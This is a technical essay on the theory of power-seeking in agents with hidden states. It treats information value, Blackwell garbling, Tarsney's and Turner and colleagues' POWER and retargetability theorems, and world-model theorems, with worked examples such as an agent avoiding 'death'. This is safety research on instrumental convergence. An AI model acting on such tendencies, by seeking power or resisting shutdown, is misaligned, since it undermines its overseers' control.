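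There are 15 ways to divide four states into groups, and each corresponds to a noiseless channel that tells the agent which group the state is in. Excluding the channel that reveals everything and the one that reveals nothing leaves 13, forming 78 pairs. Garbling one noiseless channel into another means merging groups, which is possible for only 18 of the 78 pairs. It is never possible between two different divisions with the same number of groups.

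### One goal and a limited memory

The same problem arises inside an agent that cannot remember everything it sees. Suppose the agent sees the full state but must encode it as one of a limited number of signals, then choose its action from that signal alone. Formally, the encoder is an observation channel that the agent designs itself. If there are as many signals as actions, the limit does no harm, because the agent can assign a different signal to each action and use the one for the best action.

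With fewer signals, the best encoder depends heavily on the goal. Any division of the states into groups is the best one for some goal, because a goal can reward the agent for naming the group the state is in.

Even a single goal can require different information at different memory sizes. For example, suppose there are twelve equally likely states arranged in three rows and four columns, and the goal gives 4 points for naming the right row or 5 for naming the right column. An agent whose memory can hold one of three signals should record the row, which earns 4 points every time, because covering three of the four columns would earn only 3.75 on average. With four signals, it should record the column and earn 5. The row and column are independent, so the four-signal encoding keeps none of the information in the three-signal one.

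In general, each extra signal strictly raises the optimal value until the agent can do the best thing in every state, so there is no threshold below which more memory is useless. This holds even when the goal is to open a safe with a five-bit password and a wrong attempt is disastrous. With only two signals, one can mean "the password is 00000" and the other "leave the safe alone", and the agent then opens the safe one time in 32.

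But the gain from each added signal need not shrink. Suppose there are two rows and three columns. Naming the correct row earns 8, naming the correct column earns 21, a wrong answer loses 1,000, and the agent may decline to answer. The agent earns 0 with one signal, 8 with two and 21 with three, so the third signal adds 13, more than the 8 added by the second.

### Goals that share a world

Goals agree more often if they have something in common. Suppose that rewards depend only on the action and on some part of the world, which is in condition s with probability f(s|x) when the full state is x. If all full states are equally likely, an encoder that sends signal m with probability φ(m|x) produces that signal in condition s with probability

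F(m|s) = Σₓ f(s|x) φ(m|x) / Σₓ f(s|x)

Encoder A is at least as good as encoder B for every goal of this kind exactly when B's F is a garbling of A's F. Blackwell's proof works almost unchanged with F in place of the original channel.

In the four-state example, suppose that rewards depend only on whether the state is 1. The pair test then returns "1 or 2" with certainty if the state is 1 and with probability 1/3 otherwise. Adding noise to the single-state test can reproduce these probabilities, so the single-state test is now at least as good for every goal of this kind.

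An encoder with a separate signal for each possible belief about the relevant part of the world is best for all these goals. But if the agent has at least two signals and fewer signals than possible beliefs, no single encoder limited to that many signals is best for all of them.

Goals can agree much more about which encoder is better if different actions can lead to the same outcomes and rewards depend only on outcomes. One encoder is then at least as good as another for every goal exactly when its attainable set of outcome lotteries contains the other's. This is still guaranteed when the second encoder is a garbling of the first, but it can also happen without garbling.

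For example, suppose there are four rows and five columns, and the agent can try for any of ten prizes. It gets the prize it names if it also names the right column. Naming the right row also wins the prize, but only 99% of the time. A wrong answer wins nothing. With four signals, the agent does at least as well under every goal by recording the row, since it then gets its chosen prize 99% of the time, compared with 80% if it covers four of the five columns. With five signals, it does at least as well under every goal by recording the column. The structure of this world makes the same information best for every goal, but adding a fifth signal changes which information that is, from the row to the unrelated column.

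A small change removes the agreement when there are five signals. Suppose there are ten columns, and the reliable method yields only the prize belonging to the agent's column. With four signals, all goals still favour recording the row. With a fifth, an agent should also single out a state where its favourite prize is certain, and that state depends on the goal. The disagreement matters little, though, because recording the row alone already secures 99% of what any agent could get.

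### Counting goals and averaging over them

Requiring information to be better for most goals is less demanding than requiring it to be better for every goal. But ranking information this way can produce a cycle, just as a majority of voters can prefer the first candidate to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

A small case with three equally likely states and two actions shows this. The rewards 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 go to the six combinations of state and action in every possible way, which gives an orbit of 120 different goals. There are three channels to choose from:

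- P always identifies state 1. It identifies state 2 half the time, and otherwise gives the same report as in state 3.
- Q always identifies state 3. It identifies state 1 half the time, and otherwise gives the same report as in state 2.
- R always identifies state 2. It identifies state 3 half the time, and otherwise gives the same report as in state 1.

An agent does strictly better with P than with Q under 30 of the goals, strictly better with Q under 28, and equally well under 62. Renaming the states turns P into Q, Q into R and R into P, so the counts are the same for Q against R and for R against P. A vote among the goals in this orbit therefore ranks P above Q, Q above R, and R above P.

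Such cycles arise because a vote counts which channel is better under each goal, but not by how much. Suppose that three equally common goals give P the values 3, 1 and 2, give Q the values 2, 3 and 1, and give R the values 1, 2 and 3. Then P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, each under two of the three goals, although all three channels average 2. In the orbit of 120 goals, P, Q and R also have the same average optimal value, about 1.65, compared with 1.73 for full information.

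Ranking channels by their average value across goals cannot produce a cycle, because each channel gets a single number. The same holds for ranking them by the share of goals for which each is the best channel on a fixed menu. A stricter rule ranks one channel at least as high as another only if its average is at least as high under every distribution over goals in some class. This rule also prevents cycles, but it may leave many pairs unranked.

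A version of the permutation argument for power applies to a natural class of distributions over goals, those that stay the same when rewards are permuted among outcomes. If one channel's attainable set contains a relabelled copy of another's, the first channel's average optimal value is at least as high under every distribution in the class. Relabelling only permutes the goals within each orbit, so the copy has the same average as the original. Adding more lotteries to the copy cannot lower that average.

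How many pairs this ranks depends on which permutations are allowed. If the four states can be renamed, a test for state 1 and a test for state 2 come out equal, as they should. But renaming does not rank the single-state test against the pair test. Suppose the agent must say whether the state is k, where k is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. The agent then answers correctly with probability 13/16 after the single-state test for state 1, and 3/4 after the pair test. The agent with the logarithmic score, whose goal doesn't change when the states are renamed, does better with the pair test. Both distributions over goals are symmetric between the states, but they rank the two tests in opposite orders.

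A stronger symmetry assumption can determine which test gives the higher average optimal value. Suppose there are two actions and the eight rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so that exchanging any two rewards leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The average optimal value is then 0.582 without a test, 0.613 with the single-state test, 0.617 with the pair test and 0.667 with full information, so the pair test beats the single-state test by only 0.004.

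One can treat the choice of a channel as a two-step power-seeking problem. The agent first picks a channel, which takes it to an intermediate state with no reward. It then picks a policy that uses the channel, which leads to an outcome and its reward. The average optimal value of the intermediate state is the average value of the channel. Since that state has no reward, POWER ranks channels in the same order as their average value. In this model, a tendency across goals to choose one channel over another is a tendency to seek power, so goals agree about information only to the extent that they agree about power.

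### Why no measure of power ranks every option

Tarsney proves that agreement about power is never complete. He considers a random agent, whose utility function comes from an unknown distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes does not change a utility function's probability, every region of utility functions with positive volume has positive probability, and a utility function that gives every outcome the same utility has probability zero. The agent maximises expected utility and breaks ties at random.

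A ranking of situations is a weakly convergent instrumental goal if such an agent, choosing between two situations, is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the lower-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. These conditions must hold for every permitted distribution.

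Tarsney then compares four definitions of power, all based on the attainable set of lotteries. Some refer to the interior of a set, meaning the lotteries that remain in the set after any small enough change in their probabilities.

| Situation A gives more power than B if | Strongest form of convergence |
|---|---|
| A's set contains B's and more | Strict |
| The interior of A's set contains B's set | Absolute |
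| A's set contains a relabelled copy of B's and more | Weak |
| The interior of A's set contains a relabelled copy of B's | Strict |

Free information never removes a lottery from the attainable set, so gaining it counts as gaining power under the definitions that do not involve relabelling. Tarsney concludes that the general claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal covers acquiring information, although he notes that real information is rarely or never free.

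In the two-road example, a strategy sets the probability of taking road A in each hidden state. Without a forecast the two probabilities must be equal, so the attainable lotteries form a line segment. With a perfect forecast they can differ, and the lotteries form a square with that segment as its diagonal. Because the forecast enlarges the set of attainable lotteries, an agent with a random goal is strictly more likely to choose it. But the square has no interior among all lotteries over the four final states, because the agent cannot change the probability of rain. Absolute convergence is therefore impossible, which fits the earlier finding that half of the goals gain nothing from the forecast.

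All four definitions leave many pairs of situations unranked. Tarsney shows that no complete ranking, such as one that gives every situation a score, can be even weakly convergent. His proof works for three or more outcomes, and an example with four illustrates the idea. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving each of the others with probability 1/3. The other lets it raise any single outcome to probability 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6.

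Suppose the agent's goal gives utility 0 to one outcome and 1 to the rest, with each outcome equally likely to be the bad one. Ruling out the bad outcome gives the agent an expected utility of 1, while raising the probability of a good one gives 5/6. Now suppose the goal gives utility 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest. Ruling out a bad outcome gives 1/3, while raising the probability of the good one gives 1/2. Permitted distributions can come arbitrarily close to either case, so depending on the distribution, a random agent may be almost certain to choose the first option or almost certain to choose the second. Any fixed ranking of the two options, including a tie, is therefore wrong for some permitted distributions.

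Tarsney describes the two kinds of agent as easy to please and hard to please. Easy-to-please agents mostly need protection against a few bad outcomes, while hard-to-please agents need help reaching a few good ones. Which kind of power is greater depends on how agents get their goals, and this can't be determined from the concept of power alone. Even when the distribution of goals is known, it is not always possible to rank options by how likely an agent is to choose them. With a goal drawn from the orbit of 120, an agent that breaks ties at random would choose P over Q, Q over R and R over P, each with probability 61/120.

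These results concern options that each offer something the other lacks. Full information is at least as good as any other channel for every goal. Tarsney makes a similar point about power, that almost every agent would be drawn to a situation in which it could bring about nearly any outcome it liked. Goals can disagree about which of two channels is better only when both give partial information, but that is the choice agents usually face.

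### What competence at many goals requires

If different goals depend on different information, an agent that does not yet know its goal has reason to keep all of it. Wentworth (2021) makes this precise in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. The title refers to Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Wentworth objects that they prove much less. They assume the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, and show only that if it is optimal and free of needless randomness, its output is a fixed function of that state. A device that just copies its input would count as a model in this sense.

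In Wentworth's version, the agent receives some data and stores a summary. It then receives further data, which determine the decision problem it faces, and acts using only the summary and the further data. The theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally and that its summary contains as little information as possible. It also assumes that whenever two sets of early data lead to different beliefs about the system, at least one later problem calls for different behaviour. The summary must then differ between two sets of early data exactly when they lead to different beliefs. The agent would fail at some later problem if the summary were the same for data that led to different beliefs, and it would be storing more than it needed if the summary differed for data that led to the same belief.

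In the two-road example, suppose a driver hears a forecast today and learns the purpose of the trip tomorrow. One forecast would leave the driver with a probability of 0.65 for s₁, and another with 0.85. Under the example goal, A is the better road whenever this probability is above 5/12, so a note saying "take A" would be enough for either forecast. But the trip might instead have a goal under which A is worth 0.25 in s₁ and nothing in s₂, while B is worth nothing in s₁ and 0.75 in s₂. The driver should then take A only if the probability is above 0.75, and so needs a note that shows which forecast it was.

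Such a note can use a distinct label for each belief instead of the probabilities themselves, provided the driver knows what to do with each label for every kind of trip. The knowledge is therefore spread over the whole agent, and its memory need not hold all of it. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a related result from a minimal definition of regulation, using a simpler kind of belief that records only which states are possible.

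Other theorems show that a competent agent must know how the world works, which is different from knowing its current state. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can carry out sequences of up to n subgoals in a fully observed world. They assume that for each such goal the agent succeeds at least 1−δ times as often as the best possible policy. One can then work out the world's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. If P is the true probability that action a leads from s to s′, the error in the estimate is at most

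√(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)))

With P = 1/2 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.075 for n = 100 and 0.024 for n = 1,000.

Richens and colleagues' method offers the agent either-or goals. The agent will take action a in state s a fixed number of times, and it can start with one action and try to reach s′ at most k times, or start with another and try to reach it more than k times. A competent agent's first action commits it to the likelier alternative. As k rises, the agent's choice switches when k is close to the expected number of successes, which reveals P. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The result does not extend to agents competent only at reaching a desired state in the next step, because their choices place no useful bound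 on any transition probability.

Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent would have to learn about a world it cannot fully see. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such worlds and to agents that randomize, as long as δ is below 1/2. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a fair coin between the two alternatives would always do at least half as well as the best policy, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that for deterministic agents in fully observed worlds, it is enough to use much simpler goals, each with only two alternative sequences, and that the error then shrinks roughly as (log n)/n.

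The extension holds even if every hidden state looks the same to the agent, because the goals used in the proof never require it to know where it is. The agent needs to know the transition probabilities to choose its first action. After that, moving at random is optimal, because with no time limit and no discounting it will eventually make all the required attempts. Observations therefore don't help it achieve these goals. Cifuentes notes that a time penalty might make the theorem false, and that the theorem fails for goals about observations, because an agent that sees nothing can be optimal for those goals without knowing the world behind its observations.

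Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, show that an agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must implicitly hold a model that predicts its observations. They assume that the world can be reset, which makes it possible to recreate a history and probe the agent's choices repeatedly. Recreating a belief approximately rather than exactly adds a small, bounded error but requires exponentially fewer samples.

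## The case that the power-seeking theorems carry over to hidden states

Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for agents that always see which state they are in. By 2020 the theorems no longer required an infinitely patient agent or a deterministic world, but *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* still assumed an optimal agent and a finite, fully observable environment. Full observability is easy to remove because the proofs hardly use it.

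### What the theorems compare

A policy's value for a goal r is the dot product of r and the policy's visit vector f, and the theorems concern which of two sets of visit vectors contains the best one for that goal. That comparison doesn't depend on what the agent could see while carrying out its plans. The vectors can also be lotteries over outcomes of any kind, such as whole histories, as long as the agent values a lottery by its expected utility. Tarsney's decision trees already have this form.

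Let C be the set of all lotteries the agent can bring about, and let A and B be subsets of C, such as the lotteries still available after each of two possible first actions. If swapping some outcomes in pairs turns every lottery in A into one in B, then B contains a copy of A and is at least as good for most goals.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proved a conjecture by Turner and colleagues that proportionately more goals favour a set containing many copies of another. Suppose B contains n copies of A, and the swap that produces each copy leaves the other copies and the whole set C unchanged. Then in every orbit, at least n times as many goals strictly favour B as strictly favour A. B is therefore at least as good as A for at least n/(n+1) of the goals in the orbit.

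### Goals over histories, states and actions

Suppose an agent watches a 100-by-100-pixel black-and-white image through a webcam for 50 steps and chooses one pixel to flip at each step. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies", and its later actions have no effect on what it sees. If it flips pixel 2 first, it keeps control of the image. The environment is only a rule that gives the next observation from the actions and observations so far. The image need not reveal the state of whatever is behind the camera.

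A goal here is any assignment of utilities to complete observation histories. Flipping pixel 1 kills the agent, which leaves one possible history, while flipping pixel 2 lets it survive and choose among 10,000 pixels at each of 49 further steps, which gives 10¹⁹⁶ histories. For every goal, flipping pixel 2 is at least as good as flipping pixel 1 under all but at most one in about 10¹⁹⁶ of the goal's permuted versions. Even if flipping pixel 1 only restricted the agent to two effective actions per step, it would leave about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ histories, and the set available after flipping pixel 2 would contain about 1.8 × 10¹⁸¹ copies of that smaller set.

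The size of the effect depends on what the goal is allowed to care about, which is easier to see with four pixels instead of 10,000:

| What the goal assigns utility to | Outcomes after flipping pixel 1 | Outcomes after flipping pixel 2 | Result in each orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation histories | 1 | about 3.2 × 10²⁹ | Nearly every goal finds survival at least as good |
| Final states | 1 | 8 | At least 8/9 find survival at least as good |
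| Histories of actions and observations | about 3.2 × 10²⁹ | about 3.2 × 10²⁹ | Equal numbers strictly favour each |

The second row treats the example as an MDP in which the last image lasts forever and the agent is scored on its average reward per step, so only the last image matters. Four pixels can form 16 patterns, but exactly one pixel flips at each step, so the agent can reach only the 8 patterns with the right parity. State rewards produce a much weaker tendency than arbitrary utilities over histories because many histories end in the same state.

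The tendency disappears in the last row. A dead agent can still press buttons, and a goal may depend on which buttons the agent presses, so each sequence of button presses after death counts as a separate outcome. There are as many such sequences after death as after survival. Swapping the two sets of histories therefore pairs every goal for which death is strictly better with one for which survival is strictly better.

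One can move between these cases by changing the display. If each image also shows the agent's last button press, observation histories contain all the actions, and the share of goals that favour survival falls from nearly all to half. The agent has learnt nothing, since it already knew what it had pressed. The share changes because the new display creates new outcomes over which goals can differ. A fair test of the effect of information must therefore hold the goals fixed while the observations change. Goals over hidden states meet this requirement, since rewiring a sensor does not add any hidden states.

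Noise is a more serious obstacle than limited sight. A permutation can move probabilities from one outcome to another but cannot change their values. Suppose that flipping pixel 1 also turns on an orange or purple light at random, while flipping pixel 2 turns on a red, green or blue one. Every lottery that follows flipping pixel 1 then splits its probability between two colours, and every lottery that follows flipping pixel 2 splits it among three. No permutation turns one kind of lottery into the other, so the theorem does not apply.

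Without matching probabilities, an action with more options can be better under fewer goals. Suppose one action leads to a single certain outcome, and another lets the agent choose between two lotteries, each spread evenly over three further outcomes. A goal gives utility 0 to two of the seven outcomes and 1 to the rest, so its orbit contains 21 goals. The certain outcome is strictly better under the 9 goals that give utility 0 to one outcome in each lottery. The choice of lotteries is strictly better under the 6 that give utility 0 to the certain outcome, and the remaining 6 are ties.

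### Copying the attainable set of a belief

Suppose a POMDP has finitely many hidden states, and a policy chooses each action based on the history of actions and observations. For each starting hidden state, the policy has a visit vector over hidden states. Its visit vector f from belief b is the average of these vectors, weighted by b. For a goal r, the policy's value at b is f · r, as before, and the dot product of r with each starting state's visit vector is that state's entry in the policy's alpha vector.

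Let F(b) be the attainable set of these vectors, and let V(b; r) be the largest value of f · r for any f in F(b). This maximum exists even when the problem is endless and has infinitely many policies, because there are finitely many actions and observations, and discounting makes any two policies that agree for enough initial steps nearly equal in value.

Now take two beliefs, b and b′, and a permutation φ of the hidden states that is its own inverse. Suppose that F(b) contains a copy of F(b′) under φ. Permuting a vector and a goal in the same way leaves their dot product unchanged, so

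V(b; φr) ≥ max φf′ · φr = max f′ · r = V(b′; r)

where the maxima run over all f′ in F(b′). The same inequality holds with φr in place of r. Applying φ twice restores the original goal, so this gives V(b; r) ≥ V(b′; φr). If a goal r strictly favours b′, then

V(b; φr) ≥ V(b′; r) > V(b; r) ≥ V(b′; φr)

and the permuted goal φr strictly favours b. Different goals have different permuted versions, so at least as many goals in each orbit strictly favour b as strictly favour b′. Belief b therefore wins for most goals. Its average optimal value is also at least as high under every distribution over goals that φ leaves unchanged.

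The permutation must be its own inverse. Otherwise the last inequality would concern a goal other than φr, and the chain would not compare the two beliefs under a single goal. The permutation must also act on hidden states, because rewards at beliefs are averages of rewards at hidden states and cannot in general be permuted freely.

The condition is hard to meet if the visit vector includes the present step. For an agent that cares almost only about the present, that vector is close to the belief itself, so a copy that works at every discount rate has to turn b′ into b. This means the two beliefs must contain the same probabilities, assigned to different states. POWER leaves out the present reward, so for POWER we only need to compare the vectors f − b and f′ − b′. The proof is the same, and the present beliefs no longer need to match.

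Suppose two drinks machines are in different rooms, each with a lever. The machine in the west room gives tea if the agent pushes the lever up and coffee if it pushes it down. The machine in the east room gives juice for one direction and milk for the other, but the agent doesn't know which is which, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Each drink is a final state.

If the agent could see the wiring, each room would offer a choice between two certain drinks. Swapping tea with juice and coffee with milk would turn either room's attainable set into the other's, so neither room would be better for most goals. With the wiring hidden, an agent in the east room gets juice or milk with equal probability whichever way it pushes the lever. The swap turns this into an even chance of tea or coffee. An agent in the west room can get the same odds by tossing a coin, but an agent in the east room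 cannot make any drink certain. The west room is therefore better for most goals.

Assigning rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the four drinks in every possible order gives 24 goals. The west room is strictly better under 16 of them and the east room under 4, with 4 ties. The east room is better only when juice and milk are the agent's two favourite drinks. If a label reveals the wiring, each room is strictly better under 12 goals.

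In larger worlds, hidden states make it harder to find copies, because the same replacement action has to work in every state the agent might be in, as the east room shows. If the agent could see its state, we could match the actions in two parts of the world separately for each state.

The observations need not match exactly. An agent that starts from b can imitate one that starts from b′ by adding noise to its own observations if, after relabelling, the observations available from b′ are a garbling of those available from b.

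### Free information as the simplest case

The same proof applies to free information and gives a stronger conclusion. An agent about to receive a free observation can ignore it, so its attainable set contains the uninformed agent's set itself, not just a relabelled copy.

The permutation in the proof is then the identity, which leaves every goal unchanged. The first inequality becomes V(informed; r) ≥ V(uninformed; r) for each r, so the result holds for every goal, not just most goals. The weaker "most goals" is necessary only when the proof has to relabel something, because the goal that gains is then a permuted version of the original goal.

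This also explains why information has a guarantee that survives noise, while other kinds of power often don't. In the two-road example, the two plans that use a perfect forecast each put a rescaled weight of 1/2 on two of the four final states, just as "always A" and "always B" do. The swap within s₂, which showed why half of the goals gain, turns "always A" and "always B" into the two plans that use the forecast.

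Suppose instead that the forecast is right with probability 0.85. Following it puts weight 0.425 on each of two final states and 0.075 on each of the other two. No permutation can turn weights of 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0 into these, so the copying argument can't explain why 39% of goals gain. Still, no goal loses, because all the old plans are still available.

If getting the observation takes a step or rules out a plan, the identity no longer embeds one set in the other, and we have to look for another permutation that does.

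### A world with nine states and no observations

An extreme test of the copying argument is a world where the agent never observes anything. The agent starts in a known state and can go left to a junction or right to a passage. At the junction it chooses between two lotteries, one leading to final state x₁ with probability 3/4 and y₁ with probability 1/4, and the other leading to x₂ and y₂ with the same probabilities. In the passage, both actions lead to x₃ with probability 3/4 and y₃ with probability 1/4. The agent knows the map but never finds out which final state it has reached.

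Infinitely many beliefs over nine states are possible, but this agent can only have six. In three of them, it is certain that it is in the starting state, the junction or the passage, respectively. The other three are mixed beliefs, one for each pair of final states. The belief MDP is deterministic because the agent gets no observations that could change its belief unpredictably.

If we swap the junction with the passage, x₁ with x₃, and y₁ with y₃, the visit vector for going right becomes one of the two visit vectors for going left. Going left is therefore better for most goals at every discount rate, even though the agent is blind throughout.

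For an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, only the three final lotteries matter. The two lotteries at the junction are then two copies of the one in the passage, and each swap leaves the other copy unchanged. So in each orbit, at least twice as many goals strictly favour left as strictly favour right. With independent uniform rewards, the passage has a POWER of 1/2. The junction offers the same choice as the two-road example at b = 3/4, so its POWER is about 0.631.

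The example shows that an agent can have a reason to seek power without observing anything, but it doesn't show that observations add to power. Telling the agent which final state it has reached would be useless, because it can't leave that state.

To make an observation useful, suppose a hidden coin, tossed in advance, decides whether the agent will end in an x state or a y state, and the agent sees the coin before it acts. At the junction it can now choose between x₁ and x₂ or between y₁ and y₂, depending on the coin, which raises POWER there to 2/3. In the passage it still has no choice, so POWER remains 1/2. The observation therefore widens the gap in POWER between the junction and the passage.

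### Agents that do not optimise

Everything so far assumes that the agent chooses optimally. Turner and Tadepalli replace this assumption with retargetability. Let p(X|θ) be the probability that a decision procedure with parameter θ chooses something in the set X. In the simplest case, θ is a utility function. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a permutation φ such that p(B|φθ) > p(A|φθ) whenever p(A|θ) > p(B|θ). The permutation then maps each parameter that favours A to a different one that favours B, so B is at least as likely as A under most parameters.

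A stronger version uses n permutations. Each must reverse the inequality, the permuted parameters must belong to the set Θ of parameters under consideration, and different permutations must never produce the same parameter. Then, in every orbit, at least n times as many parameters favour B as favour the alternative.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which one direction leads to death by a ghost and the other to a cherry or an apple. Assigning utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in every order gives six utility functions. A utility maximiser and a utility minimiser each avoid the ghost under four of them. An agent that chooses outcomes with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their utility is more likely than not to avoid the ghost, also under four. A satisficer picks at random among outcomes with a utility of at least 3, so it always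 avoids the ghost under two of the functions and is equally likely to die or survive under the other four. By contrast, an agent that always walks into the ghost, whatever its utility function, is not retargetable.

These are all cases of a general theorem about procedures whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available lotteries. If B contains n copies of A, and each permutation leaves the full set C unchanged, then at least n times as many utility functions make B more likely as make A more likely. The lotteries can come from anywhere, so the theorem can apply to visit vectors over hidden states. It covers the blind agent above when only its final lotteries matter, including versions that satisfice or minimise.

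The condition on C matters when the agent need not be optimal. The drinks machines do not satisfy it, because swapping tea with juice turns a guaranteed tea into a guaranteed juice, which the agent cannot get. An optimal agent still favours the west room under most goals. Suppose instead that the drinks have rewards of 4, 3, 1 and 0 in some order, and the agent picks whichever option has an expected reward closest to 2. It then picks the east room under 16 of the 24 goals and the west room under the other 8, because averaging the rewards of two drinks often gives a value near 2.

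Hidden states can also make an agent impossible to retarget. Swapping the rewards of juice and milk doesn't change what an agent in the unlabelled east room gets, which is an even mixture of the two however well it plans. Once the agent can read a label, the same swap changes which drink it gets.

The theorem also requires permuted reward vectors to stay in the parameter set Θ, and *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) keeps this requirement when it restates the theorem for trained agents. If a designer can reward only what a sensor registers, two hidden states that look the same to the sensor must have the same reward, so a swap that gives them different rewards would leave Θ.

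Turner and Tadepalli also note that their basic counting theorem does not assume a finite environment, but say they do not see how to apply it to POMDPs with infinitely many states. One difficulty is that a goal over infinitely many states can have an infinite orbit, so counting the goals on each side may not show which side has more. A POMDP with finitely many hidden states avoids this problem, even though it has infinitely many beliefs, because the permutations act on the hidden states.

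For trained systems, the parameter can be the reward function used in training, and p the probability that training produces a policy that reaches a given set of outcomes. The system need not have the reward function as its goal, and Turner and Tadepalli cite Turner's 2022 argument that it often won't. In many training methods, reward determines how the network's weights change, but this does not guarantee that the network will try to get reward in new situations. The question is then whether changing the rewards would change what the trained agent does.

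They apply this test to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so an optimal agent leaves the room for most goals that depend only on the screen visible at step 1,000. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, explores too poorly to leave the room under any of the item-based rewards they consider, so permuting those rewards cannot retarget it to the rooms beyond. They expect a better explorer such as Go-Explore to be much more retargetable, and speculate that the same holds for increasingly capable algorithms in general.

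Retargetability concerns which options an agent tends to choose and does not guarantee that the agent will use them well. Suppose a third machine has a safe button worth 10 and a lever worth 2 if pushed the right way and −4 if pushed the wrong way. The two ways are equally likely to be right. A satisficer that accepts any plan with an expected reward of at least 1 will press the safe button and get 10, because pushing the lever either way is worth −1 on average. A free label showing the right way gives it nine plans, one for each combination of actions in the two cases. Six of these are acceptable, with expected rewards of 10, 6, 6, 3, 3 and 2. If the satisficer chooses among them at random, its expected reward falls from 10 to 5, even though its attainable set has grown and the best plan in it is as good as before.

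## What treating the belief as the state preserves and what it loses

The belief MDP is fully observed, so beliefs can safely take the place of states in any argument that concerns one goal at a time. But the theorems of Turner and colleagues also rely on permuting goals and on there being finitely many states, and both parts need modification for a belief MDP. The theorems therefore can't be applied as they stand to reach these results more quickly.

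### What carries over exactly

The optimal value in the belief MDP satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a belief into what the agent earns now and what it can expect later:

V(b) = maxₐ [ρ(b, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(bₐₒ)]

Here bₐₒ is the belief after action a and observation o. An agent that picks a maximising action at every belief also behaves optimally in the original POMDP.

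Kori and Watanabe (2026) prove in *From Coalgebraic Determinization to Belief Construction for Partial Observability* that the belief construction preserves the expected total reward. They divide each step into two operations. The first applies the transition probabilities to the belief, and the second splits the result into a separate belief for each observation. Their proof treats both operations abstractly, so it also covers agents that track only which states are possible, without probabilities.

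In their example, the agent's first action gives a reward of 1 and leads to s₁ or s₂, which are equally likely and look the same to the agent. Action a then gives 1 in s₁ and 0 in s₂, while action b gives 0 in s₁ and 2 in s₂. Action b has the higher expected reward, so the highest expected total is 1 + 1 = 2 in both the POMDP and its belief MDP. An agent that could tell s₁ from s₂ would have an expected total of 5/2. The belief MDP has the lower value even though it is fully observed, because its agent still can't tell the two states apart.

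Treating the belief as the state also preserves visit vectors. If a policy spends expected discounted time m(b) at each belief b, its visit vector over hidden states is f = Σ m(b)·b. When rewards depend only on the hidden state, the total reward over beliefs is f · r, just as in the POMDP. The optimal value for every goal is therefore unchanged, and so are average optimal value and POWER for any distribution over goals.

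### Rewards at beliefs cannot be permuted freely

Turner and colleagues let a goal give any reward to any state, so they can permute the rewards freely. A belief's reward, however, must be the average of the hidden states' rewards, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose there are two hidden states, with rewards r₁ and r₂, and consider three beliefs: certainty of state 1, certainty of state 2, and even odds. Their rewards must be r₁, r₂ and (r₁ + r₂)/2. Now swap the rewards of "certain of state 1" and "even odds". A goal can produce the swapped rewards only if r₁ is the mean of (r₁ + r₂)/2 and r₂, which requires r₁ = r₂.

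Whenever r₁ and r₂ differ, the even-odds belief must get the middle of the three numbers. Of the six permutations, only the identity and the swap of r₁ and r₂ ensure this.

The same holds for any number of hidden states, provided the beliefs considered include certainty of each state. A permutation of beliefs that always turns goals into goals must preserve averages, so it extends to a linear map of the whole belief space onto itself. Such a map sends corners, which are the certain beliefs, to corners, so the permutation only renames hidden states.

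Ignoring this restriction can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the left door lets the agent choose whether to settle permanently in state 1 or state 2. The right door leads to three buttons, which put the agent permanently in state 1 with probability 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 and otherwise in state 2, and the agent doesn't learn which. The belief MDP then has two final beliefs on the left and three on the right. If five different rewards could be assigned to these beliefs in any order, the highest would be on the right in 72 of the 120 arrangements. But under every real goal that distinguishes the two states, a random mixture of them is worse than the better state, so the left door is strictly better.

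Rewards cannot be independent across all beliefs, for the same reason. If r₁ and r₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, each has variance 1/12. The reward of the even-odds belief is their average, which has variance 1/24 and a correlation of about 0.71 with each of them. If an agent can settle in any of the three beliefs, treating their rewards as independent and uniform gives a POWER of 3/4, but the correct figure is 2/3. Adding more mixed beliefs would bring the mistaken figure closer to 1 and leave the correct one unchanged.

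Some worlds allow the reward at each belief to be chosen independently. In the nine-state world without observations, no two of the agent's six possible beliefs share a hidden state, so for any six rewards, some goal assigns them to those beliefs. But swapping the reward of a belief that is certain of one state with that of a mixed belief usually requires a goal from a different orbit, so a vote over such swaps would no longer compare permutations of one goal.

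The restriction also breaks a construction that Turner and colleagues use to move between discount rates. They show that for any goal at one rate, some goal at any other rate has the same optimal policies. The new goal's reward for state s at rate γ* is V(s) − γ* maxₐ E[V(s′)], where V is the optimal value at the old rate. When the states are beliefs, V has kinks, so this expression is generally not linear in the belief, in which case no goal over hidden states produces it.

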